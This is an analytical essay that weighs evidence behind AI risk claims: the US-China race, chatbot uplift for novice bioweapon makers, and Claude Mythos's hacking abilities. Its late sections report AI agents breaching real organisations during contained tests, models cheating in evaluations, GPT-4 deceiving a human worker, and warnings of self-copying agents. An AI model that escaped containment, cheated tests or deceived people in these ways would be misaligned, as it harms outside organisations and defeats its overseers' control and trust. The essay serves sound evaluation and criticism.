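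People also use the same fear to argue for opposite policies. Amodei used China's progress to argue for tighter controls on chips, which would hold back his company's Chinese competitors. In November 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told the *Financial Times* China was going to win the AI race, and complained about American regulation. He later said China was "nanoseconds behind" the United States. Nvidia would like to sell more chips in China, and Huang has argued that export controls only help Chinese chipmakers.

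Chinese companies attract customers and talented staff when people think they have caught up with American ones. Khrushchev also benefited when people thought the Soviet Union had caught up, but the companies' boasts are easier to check than his were.

People who want AI companies to slow down or accept regulation gain from showing that there is no race. They include researchers worried about human extinction and critics who think such worries distract from present harms. Under Friedman's theory, one would expect little opposition to the companies, but these opponents are organised and can run their own tests. The companies still have the stronger reason to spend money on the argument, because they would bear most of the cost of strict regulation.

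### The race as a reason not to regulate

Vice President JD Vance said in a speech in Paris in February 2025 that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) use the history of nuclear power to answer this argument. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry.

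Khlaaf and Myers West's main example is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. During a real arms race with the Soviet Union, Starr asked how much danger the public would accept from a nuclear plant. He proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly equal to the ordinary risks of daily life, and a far lower target for designers. He thought engineers should measure the risk and elected governments should decide how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies now do both, and that the companies' promises to avoid "catastrophe" include no number that anyone could check.

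They also think that haste could weaken the American military. A commercial model may contain flaws that an enemy can exploit, and the US Navy's chief information officer has advised against using such models in operations. This is a good reply to people who assume that moving faster makes the country stronger.

Their attack on the nuclear comparison is less convincing. They say that nuclear weapons give tangible proof of what they can do, while claims about AI are hard to verify. Yet Soviet missiles were tangible, and in 1960 the intelligence agencies still could not count them, whereas testers can now examine a Chinese model directly. They also accuse AI safety organisations of using the supposed race to speed up military use of AI, but many people, including Rendall and colleagues, oppose racing because they fear human extinction.

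Even a real race would not justify rejecting every rule. Suppose American companies are four months ahead and a law makes them test each new model for three weeks before release. Their lead falls to a little over three months and then stays there. A law that slowed American progress by a fifth would be more serious, because the lead would disappear in 20 months if China kept its present pace. The lead would last longer if Chinese companies depend on copying American work. Officials who reject a safety rule because of China should say how much they think it would shorten the American lead.

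## Claims that AI helps novices make biological weapons

The claim that AI helps novices make biological weapons is harder to test than a claim about what a published AI model can do, which anyone can check by running the model. It depends on uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI system than with the other means they have. To measure uplift, researchers have to compare people who have the AI system with people who have only the ordinary internet. The best-known warnings of 2023 came from exercises that had no internet-only group.

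### The warnings of 2023

Dario Amodei warned a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023 that AI might soon help people carry out biological attacks. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) described Anthropic as a company that develops and publishes ways to make AI safer. Fox News reported that he said Anthropic had studied the danger for six months with biosecurity experts, and that some steps in making these weapons needed knowledge that "can't be found on Google or in textbooks". The Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* reported that he saw a substantial risk that in two to three years AI would "fill in all the missing pieces" and enable many more people to carry out large-scale attacks. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* gave only the lower end of that range,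 "in as little as two years".

By mentioning Google, Amodei identified the right comparison, but he told the senators what AI tools could supply and not how well people with a search engine would have done. Anthropic held the evidence, and nobody could have repeated its study from what he said.

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students with no scientific training tested whether chatbots would help them cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had named four possible pathogens and given general guidance on obtaining them. The paper concludes that such models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible" once someone credibly identifies those agents, even to people with little or no laboratory training. But the students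 didn't make any pathogens, and there was no comparison group using a search engine instead. The exercise showed that the chatbots' safeguards were weak, but it didn't establish that the models will make these agents widely accessible.

In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), Jonas Sandbrink made the more careful claim that language models, the systems behind chatbots, could give more people access to existing knowledge and so might lower the barriers to misuse.

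Sceptics replied that a chatbot offered nothing a search engine couldn't find. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes a response from Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risks. He sees a stark difference between getting all the information put together in reply to one question and searching for the pieces yourself, probably without success. Both arguments are plausible, but neither side had measured anything.

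### Plans on paper

In January 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published a study comparing people who had a chatbot and the internet with people who had only the internet. RAND asked 36 people, some experts and some novices, to plan a biological attack on paper. The quality of the plans did not differ significantly between the groups. People using one model scored slightly lower than those with the internet alone, and people using another scored slightly higher. The participants used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to answer.

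OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and half of each group could also use OpenAI's GPT-4 model. They answered questions about making a biological threat, and graders scored the answers for accuracy on a ten-point scale. Biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with it scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance could fairly easily have produced it.

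These results were weak evidence against the boldest claims of 2023. Both studies used groups too small to detect anything but large effects, and no participants did laboratory work. OpenAI was also testing its own product. Much stronger models soon made both studies out of date.

### Better than the experts at answering questions

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory work, a skill people normally learn by practice. The Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that about three dozen leading experts averaged 22 per cent on portions of the test in 2025, while the latest models score 55 to 61 per cent on their own. OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 per cent of virologists on questions from their own specialities, according to a post for METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models.

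Developers had used such tests to rule out the danger, since a model that knew less than an expert could hardly turn a beginner into one. Once models outscored the experts, developers could no longer use the tests this way, but the high scores did not show that a beginner could make a biological weapon. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which places a newer model among the top scorers, says that the virology test does not directly assess laboratory work or how much a model improves a user's results.

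OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards in 2025, saying they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. One common safeguard is a classifier, a separate program that screens conversations and blocks those that look dangerous.

An inability to rule something out is weak evidence that it exists, as Team B's missing submarine detector showed. The companies did not claim it was stronger evidence, and they chose safeguards they could loosen later. The METR post, by a co-author of the laboratory trial described below, argues that safeguards should come before proof, because classifiers take months to build and a company that waits for proof will have nothing ready. That is a good argument for having safeguards, but "cannot rule out" gives no probability, and a company can say it of almost any danger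 that nobody has tested.

The safeguards can also stop a closed model from giving scientists answers that are freely available elsewhere. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's post on bede.im, describes how Claude Opus 5.5 refused a routine question about preparing clinical samples. The open-weight models all answered it. A colleague who knows the subject gave the best of their answers 85 per cent and the older Claude Opus 5's answer 75 per cent, though one question and one grader are weak evidence of which model is better.

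### 153 beginners in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site ran a trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

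Before the draw that assigned them to groups, all participants received four hours of training in using AI models. They then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Nobody taught them laboratory techniques there, except how to work safely. They worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the organisers chose harmless materials and kept the tasks separate. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had made them.

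Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, against five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people who used the chatbots more were no better at growing cells. Beginners have little chance of noticing a chatbot's mistakes, and Joe Torres, one of the trial's leaders, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

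The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) how many participants would complete the core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trial team's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
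| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the least accurate estimates, even for people working without AI, although they knew the work best. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard the work is for beginners.

### Four people against five

So few people finished that three more in the AI group would have raised its success rate from 0.8 times the internet group's to about 1.4 times. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that the numbers were so low because a person has to succeed at every task to complete the sequence, and the chances multiply. Someone with a 55 per cent chance at one task and 30 per cent at each of the other two would complete all three only about 5 per cent of the time.

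Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that, because completion was so rare, their trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

They then pooled the data from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 per cent of beginners succeeded at a task with the internet alone, the best guess with AI would be 28 per cent, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 52 per cent. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

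The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but its data are still consistent with the chatbots helping enough to worry about. It also didn't test what a determined person could do with more time. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find. But they allowed no study outside the sessions, and 40 per cent of the AI group never showed a chatbot a photograph of their work.

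### Newer evidence

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger effect for work done entirely on a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

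*Novice Uplift?*, a post in a personal newsletter, objects that accuracy rose only from 5 to 17 per cent. (The ratio of those rounded rates is 3.4, so the published multiple presumably comes from a statistical adjustment.) The objection is fair but incomplete. The novices were still wrong about five times in six, but they had improved a great deal.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) gave reasons to doubt that the two studies can be fully reconciled by saying that chatbots can answer questions but can't teach hands-on skills. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND had gone back to the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. In the original analysis of the DNA task, poor laboratory technique had seemed to be the problem, because 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the right ones but only 12 went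 on to succeed.

But many of the 56 had asked for wrong materials as well as right ones. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. Of the 29 who could have succeeded, 12 did, a rate of 41 per cent instead of 21. People who choose the right materials may also be more careful at the bench, so the rate would probably be lower than 41 per cent if everyone had used the right materials and method. Still, part of the failure came from bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes.

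This is a good reason to expect more uplift from current models. However, the researchers checked advice and did not test new beginners in a laboratory, so they did not measure that uplift.

### Who gains

Developers of closed models benefit from alarm about AI and biological weapons. Warning that a product could help make a weapon also makes the product seem powerful, and strict rules on biological risk would most hurt open-weight competitors, whose users can remove the safeguards. But these warnings also invite regulation of the developers who give them, and the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests annoy scientists who pay for the models.

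Developers of open models benefit if people believe that everything dangerous is already available, and this can affect which comparison they choose. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares an open model with other open models and finds that it answers virology questions no better than they do, though about as well as human experts. This comparison is a reasonable way to judge what one more release adds. But if every developer uses it, each can report that its model adds nothing, even when all the models have become far more useful than a search engine.

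Biosecurity organisations attract money and attention when people fear an attack. Sentinel Bio, which funds work against pandemics, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped pay for the laboratory trial. Each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. A biosecurity funder had little to gain from a finding that novices mostly failed, but the team published it. The team had also registered its main measure beforehand.

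Research on these claims may become harder to keep independent of AI companies. Zhang, who was at Scale AI when the computer study came out, has worked at OpenAI since June, according to the Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. OpenAI and Anthropic have also committed up to £200 million to a new British government laboratory that will study AI and biological weapons, twice what the government is contributing.

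### Did the warnings change?

Parry and colleagues measured how much the result changed forecasters' minds. Before the trial reported, the median forecaster gave a 0.3 per cent chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, including one caused by a laboratory accident, that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2 per cent. A small change was reasonable, because an attack also requires somebody who wants to carry one out. Even if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the median forecaster would put the risk at only 0.7 per cent.

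Public warnings changed less clearly. Early in 2026, shortly before the trial's results came out, Amodei was still worried that AI would give intelligence to "malicious (but otherwise average) people". In April, two months after the results, biosecurity experts who test chatbots for AI companies told the *New York Times* what the models had given them. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said a chatbot had given him steps he had not thought to ask about, which he found chilling. But an expert's conversation with a chatbot has the same weakness as the 2023 classroom exercise, and Relman also had the expertise to recognise which answers were good.

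Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected publicly available information and did not enable real-world harm. Sceptics had made the same argument in 2023, when Anthropic's Amodei was stressing what a Google search could not supply. His claim and Anthropic's later reply could both be true, of different answers, but each suited the company at the time.

By June 2026 Anthropic was making a narrower claim, about "well-resourced threat actors" rather than novices. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the safety document published with the models, it said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift" such actors. It judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's tests offer some evidence that experts benefit. In a planning exercise with an earlier Mythos model, biologists with doctorates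 scored 0.64 out of 1 with its help and 0.37 with the internet alone, although none of their plans was fully workable.

Experts would probably gain more from AI than beginners, since they know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, but nobody has published a laboratory trial with experts. Well-resourced groups also need the help less; the Soviet Union, for example, developed biological weapons without AI.

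Other scientists now worry more about models trained on DNA and genomes than about chatbots. In a September 2026 *New York Times* analysis, summarised by the Greek news site Enikos, the Stanford biologist Drew Endy said models like Claude have a relatively limited effect on present risk. That month Anthropic said it had blocked several attempts to use its models by people who may have wanted to turn pathogens into weapons. Only Anthropic has the records, so outsiders can't tell how far those people would have got.

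The best check on the claim about novices would be to repeat the trial with newer models. The METR post proposes doing this about twice a year. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters expected 7 per cent of an AI group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11 per cent in 2030. Nobody had published a repeat by November 2026, four months after the later of Amodei's two dates.

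## Warnings of catastrophic cyberattack, from the 1990s to Claude Mythos

Testing whether an AI system can break into a computer is much cheaper than testing whether it can help a beginner grow a virus, because researchers need no volunteers or laboratory. They can repeat the test whenever a company releases a new model, but they can't test how much harm a successful attack would do to a country. Most of the evidence about that harm comes from the decades before AI systems could write programs, when people were already predicting catastrophe from computer attacks.

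### The electronic Pearl Harbor

In June 1991 the security consultant Winn Schwartau told a congressional subcommittee that American computers were so poorly protected that they were "an electronic Pearl Harbor waiting to happen". Officials repeated the comparison for the next twenty years. In October 2012 Defense Secretary Leon Panetta warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would cause physical destruction and loss of life.

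In a 2011 paper, "Loving the Cyber Bomb?", Jerry Brito and Tate Watkins of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University called such warnings threat inflation and compared them with the argument for invading Iraq. The public could not verify the evidence, and reporters passed the claims on. Officials also lumped together spying, theft, vandalism and war, which makes a catastrophe seem more likely than it is. Spying and theft happen every day, and someone who hears that the Pentagon suffers thousands of "attacks" may picture thousands of attempts to cut off the power.

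In work published from 2011 onwards, Sean Lawson, who studies communication at the University of Utah, compared "cyber-doom" scenarios with real blackouts, natural disasters and wartime bombing. People in those events mostly did not panic, and societies recovered better than planners had feared. In his view, the social collapse after the attack was often the least realistic part of a scenario.

Large attacks since then have done serious damage, but far less than the scenarios described. An attack on Ukrainian power companies in December 2015 cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. In May 2017 WannaCry, a ransomware program (one that locks files and demands payment), made British hospitals cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. NotPetya, which Russian military intelligence released in Ukraine the next month, spread around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, by the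 White House's estimate. That is probably more than a sceptic would have guessed in 2011. But Russia used missiles to cause longer blackouts in Ukraine, striking power stations from October 2022.

### 80.83 per cent

AI entered this argument in 2025, when Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues claimed that 80 per cent of ransomware attacks were "AI-driven". Their working paper, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, came from a cybersecurity programme at MIT's Sloan School of Management. Two of its four authors worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity vendor, and one of them had co-founded the company.

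The paper is dated 10 April 2025. Five months later, in *When Ransomware Meets AI* on the trade site SecureWorld, Sivesind (2025) repeated the exact figure, 80.83 per cent of some 2,800 incidents from 2023 and 2024. Sivesind assured readers that the number came from real-world data, and described criminals using AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) to run whole campaigns.

Security researchers publicly criticized the paper in the last week of October. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, pointed out that the paper cited advisories from the US government's cybersecurity agency, none of which mentioned AI. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* reports that the paper also referred to malware that had been inactive for years, and that critics could not tell how the researchers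 had decided that an attack involved AI. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes Kevin Beaumont, who investigates break-ins, as writing that incident responders still mostly found "the classics", such as stolen passwords and equipment that nobody had updated. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that Marcus Hutchins, who had stopped WannaCry, laughed at the methods.

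By 4 November MIT Sloan had withdrawn the paper and given the accompanying blog post a more neutral title. The correction came nearly seven months after the date on the paper, but only about a week after people who knew the subject began to complain. They could work quickly because the advisories were public and their own records of attacks were better evidence than the paper offered. The university also had a reputation to protect. Most of the delay came before the paper reached someone who would check it, which the trade press did not do.

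The figure's meaning also changed as people repeated it. An attack might count as "AI-driven" because a gang used a chatbot to polish an email, or because an AI agent planned and carried out the whole attack. TechRadar wrote in its summary that AI played a "significant role", which could mean either. Giving the figure to two decimal places adds nothing without a stated method for identifying AI use in an attack. Still, the withdrawn claim covered only 2023 and 2024, and the models improved a great deal in the next eighteen months.

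### Anthropic withholds a model

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The company explained why in *Project Glasswing* (2026), writing that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. It reported that in a few weeks Mythos had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It expected other developers to have similar models before long and warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

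Anthropic described three examples, which the software's maintainers had already fixed. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automatic testing tools had run five million times. It also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

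Anthropic gave the model to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could check their own systems. It promised them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

Anthropic could not publish its evidence for most of the flaws without helping criminals. Eisenhower had a similar problem with the U-2 photographs. As a partial solution, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of the details. A hash is a short string of characters that anyone who has a document can calculate from it, but that does not reveal its contents. When the company releases the document, readers can recalculate the string and confirm that nobody has changed the text since April. The hash proves that the document existed by then, but readers cannot judge whether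 the flaw was serious until the release.

The press reaction went further than Anthropic's announcement. Nolan (2026), reporting for *Fortune* that day, wrote that the company feared the model would make large-scale AI-driven attacks more likely that year. Thomas Friedman of the *New York Times* called the restricted release a "terrifying warning sign" and wrote that if such a tool became widely available, every criminal and terrorist organisation could hack any major infrastructure system. Anthropic had said only that attacks could become more frequent and destructive, and had given no probability for either.

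### Three objections

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, replied the day after the announcement with *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He argued that the demonstration had been too easy, that smaller models could do much of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than earlier models. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the Georgetown University computer scientist Cal Newport made a similar case in more detail.

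The demonstration was an attack on the Firefox browser. Modern browsers run code from websites inside a "sandbox", which stops it from reaching the rest of the computer. Marcus objected that Anthropic had tested its model with sandboxing turned off, and Newport cites the researcher Philo Groves, who noted that the attack also built on flaws an earlier Claude model had discovered. So the demonstration did not show that Mythos could take over an ordinary reader's computer through a web page. This is a good objection to Friedman's column but a weaker one to Anthropic's broader claim, which did not depend on Firefox.

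The comparison with smaller models got the most attention. Stanislav Fort, of the security startup AISLE, gave eight existing models one of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, and all eight spotted it. The head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, said cheap models had recovered much of the same analysis as Mythos. A commenter on Newport's article, which counts these as two findings, pointed out that the Hugging Face executive had been describing AISLE's experiment. The commenter also quoted AISLE's caveat. Its researchers had given each model the faulty piece of code directly, often with a hint about what to look for, and called the results an upper limit on what the models would achieve if they had to search a whole program.

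That caveat is important because two models can both pass AISLE's test yet differ greatly in how many false alarms they raise. Suppose one of a program's 10,000 functions contains a serious flaw, and both models recognise it when shown it. If one model also flags 5 per cent of the sound functions and the other flags 0.1 per cent, running them on the whole program would give engineers about 500 false reports to read from the first and about 10 from the second. AISLE also had a commercial reason to play down Mythos, since its business would suffer if customers thought that only the largest models could do this work.

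Newport's best point is that Mythos's skill was not new, although Friedman's readers thought the model had suddenly acquired it. Anthropic had already said that its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, found more than 500 serious flaws, some of them decades old. In 2024 GPT-4 could exploit 87 per cent of the known flaws that researchers gave it. The alarm in April 2026 was therefore a reaction to steady progress that most people hadn't been following.

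Newport argues that the improvement was solid but incremental, citing CyberGym, a test on which Mythos scored 83.1 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6 per cent. These scores are not enough to judge the size of the improvement, because some of the test's tasks have faulty descriptions and the best models were already close to the highest achievable score.

### Finding a flaw and using it

Two months later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence and separated two skills that both sides had confused. An attacker must first find a vulnerability, which is a weakness in a program. The attacker must then develop an exploit, which means working out exactly what to send to the program so that the weakness does something useful to them, such as running their own code.

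The evidence on exploits favours Anthropic. Epoch combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index, drew a straight line through the scores of leading models since early 2025, and found that Mythos arrived about seven months before the line would have reached its score. The 90 per cent interval is 3 to 13 months ahead of the trend. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in the same period, was about three months ahead.

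One test in the index, ExploitBench, is relevant to Marcus's first objection. It contains 41 real flaws in the part of a browser that runs website code, with the standard protections switched on. Mythos did much better on it than earlier models. However, the test stops at running code inside the sandbox, so it doesn't show that a model can get out.

Epoch also explains why some careful people thought Mythos was no better than GPT-5.5. Anthropic had given testers an earlier version than the one it released to its partners in April, and that earlier version was close to GPT-5.5. Several of the tests first used for the comparison also left little room for a better model to score higher. The sceptics who relied on those results interpreted them correctly.

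The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear, although it looks dramatic. Twenty-one large organisations publicly recorded 142 per cent more serious vulnerabilities in April than their 2025 level, and 262 per cent more in May. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. But the partners had just received up to $100 million of free computing for the search. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending, and nobody has published that comparison.

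The partners' assessments should also be read with caution. Palo Alto Networks said models like Mythos had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks, but it sells security products and gains if customers believe attacks are about to get worse. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos as good as elite human researchers but said it had not found any new class of flaw.

Mythos's weakest result came from curl, a data-transfer program whose maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw and reported four that weren't real. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Curl is only one program, and a hard test because the earlier checks may have left few flaws to find. Still, if Mythos had been far better than earlier tools at finding flaws, one would have expected it to stand out there.

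Epoch concludes that Mythos is better at finding flaws in practice mainly because it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter. It can often write the exploit, which proves that the flaw is real. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained for Anthropic, in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, that this ability had worried the company most, along with the model's ability to join several exploits into a complete attack. Yet the most widely quoted claim in April was about thousands of vulnerabilities. Anthropic had weaker evidence of a leap in finding flaws than in exploiting them, so critics targeted that claim.

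### Three attempts out of ten

Britain's AISI tested Mythos independently within weeks of the announcement. On isolated expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, it succeeded 73 per cent of the time. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in a 32-step simulation of an attack on a company network, Mythos took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Mythos failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes the kind of equipment that runs factories and power plants, though it got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching that equipment.

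In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on the company network and 3 of 10 on Cooling Tower. GPT-5.5 and the earlier version of Mythos each took over the company network in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to compare models precisely. If the two versions of Mythos had been equally good, their nine successes would still have split six to three, or more unevenly, about 37 per cent of the time by chance. The results for Cooling Tower suggest that the newer version was better, but those numbers are also small. AISI later found cheating behaviour in all of its cyber evaluations, which is another reason not to rely on exact scores. The results do establish that at least two companies' models could finish the whole attack.

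The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one in several ways. AISI started the model inside the network, so it did not have to break in. The network had no active defenders and lacked common defensive tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access, but said it could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Computing ran a much more dramatic headline, *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

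A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much defenders might matter. Suppose a model takes over an undefended network in 3 of 10 attempts, and on a defended network each of the 32 steps has a 5 per cent chance of raising an alarm that gets the model thrown out. Its chance of completing all 32 steps unnoticed is 0.95 to the power of 32, or about 19 per cent, so its overall chance of success drops from 30 per cent to about 6 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance of an alarm at each step, it drops to about 1 per cent. A model that learned to avoid raising alarms would do better.

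But a 6 per cent chance of getting in is more useful to a thief than to someone who wants to black out a city. A thief who attacks 50 companies has about a 95 per cent chance of getting into at least one, and doesn't much care which. Someone planning a catastrophe needs to get into particular targets, usually among the better defended, and keep them out of action. The AISI results therefore support a warning about more crime better than a warning about national collapse.

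### When the tests escaped

In mid-2026, AI agents breached real organisations during tests that were meant to keep them contained. This happened in tests run by AI companies and by AISI, which disclosed that agents in a routine evaluation had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations".

These breaches support two claims. The first is that current models can attack live systems, so sceptics can no longer say that the ability exists only in simulations. The second is that models sometimes do this without being told to attack those systems. The second claim had played little part in the April debate, which was about criminals getting hold of Mythos. Keeping a model from the public does not prevent attacks that begin in tests run by its developer or a government.

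The test results don't support the claim that a beginner could do the same, because the people running the tests were specialists with a lot of computing power. They also don't show that such an attack would shut down banks or power stations.

### Fear as advertising

Marcus wrote that "to a certain degree" he felt "we were played", because the announcement had led the media and the public to expect an immediate threat. The security researcher Bruce Schneier made a similar charge in a video interview, *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*. He thought many smaller models were just as capable.

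Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that frightening stories about AI can serve as advertising. It compares system cards to the side effects listed in a drug advertisement, except that companies publish the cards voluntarily. Its example is a story from GPT-4's card in which the model seems to deceive a human worker. The card left out the prompts and other help that people had given the model. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and others then retold the story to large audiences, which the essay calls the best advertising money can't buy.

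The omission from the GPT-4 card is a real fault because it makes the story misleading, like the ski-slope warning that Benjamin Friedman imagined. The wider argument about motives is harder to assess. Anthropic did have something to gain. It planned to sell Mythos to its partners once their free credits ran out, and by October it had also written a prospectus for selling shares to the public, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. The April announcement also argued that the danger was another reason for America and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI.

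On the other hand, a company that withholds its best product gives up sales. *Against credulous AI hype*, a sceptical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes figures showing that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the three months before the announcement. That growth can't have come from fear of a model the public hadn't heard of. It makes a desperate stunt less likely, though the company may still have wanted publicity.

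The advertising theory would be more useful if it predicted which claims were false. A company that exaggerates for publicity would be expected to do so where nobody can check. Anthropic let a government institute test Mythos, and it reported flaws to maintainers who could have said if they weren't real. Its most important claim, about exploits, held up in outside testing. Outsiders cannot fully check the claim that Mythos found nearly all the flaws without human guidance, because only Anthropic has the full records. Newport advises readers to disregard almost everything AI companies say until someone independent has verified it. This is sensible in the first days after an announcement, but by the summer of 2026 other people had checked a good part of what Anthropic had said.

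### Rehearsing the day after

Warnings grew more dramatic in the autumn. In September Dario Amodei warned that AI agents acting together might seize control of the internet, "potentially" doing hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens After a Major AI Disaster* reports this warning along with a reply from Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, who called it "far-fetched". In October Anthropic wrote that AI systems able to copy themselves unstoppably across the internet might be only months away, according to *Lídři v oblasti AI čekají na „AIpokalypsu“* from the Czech broadcaster ČT24.

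A single $200 billion event would cost about twenty times as much as NotPetya, and Anthropic's own rough estimate for all cybercrime worldwide is around $500 billion a year. Amodei's "potentially" covers any probability above zero, so the warning is worst-case reasoning, whatever private evidence is behind it.

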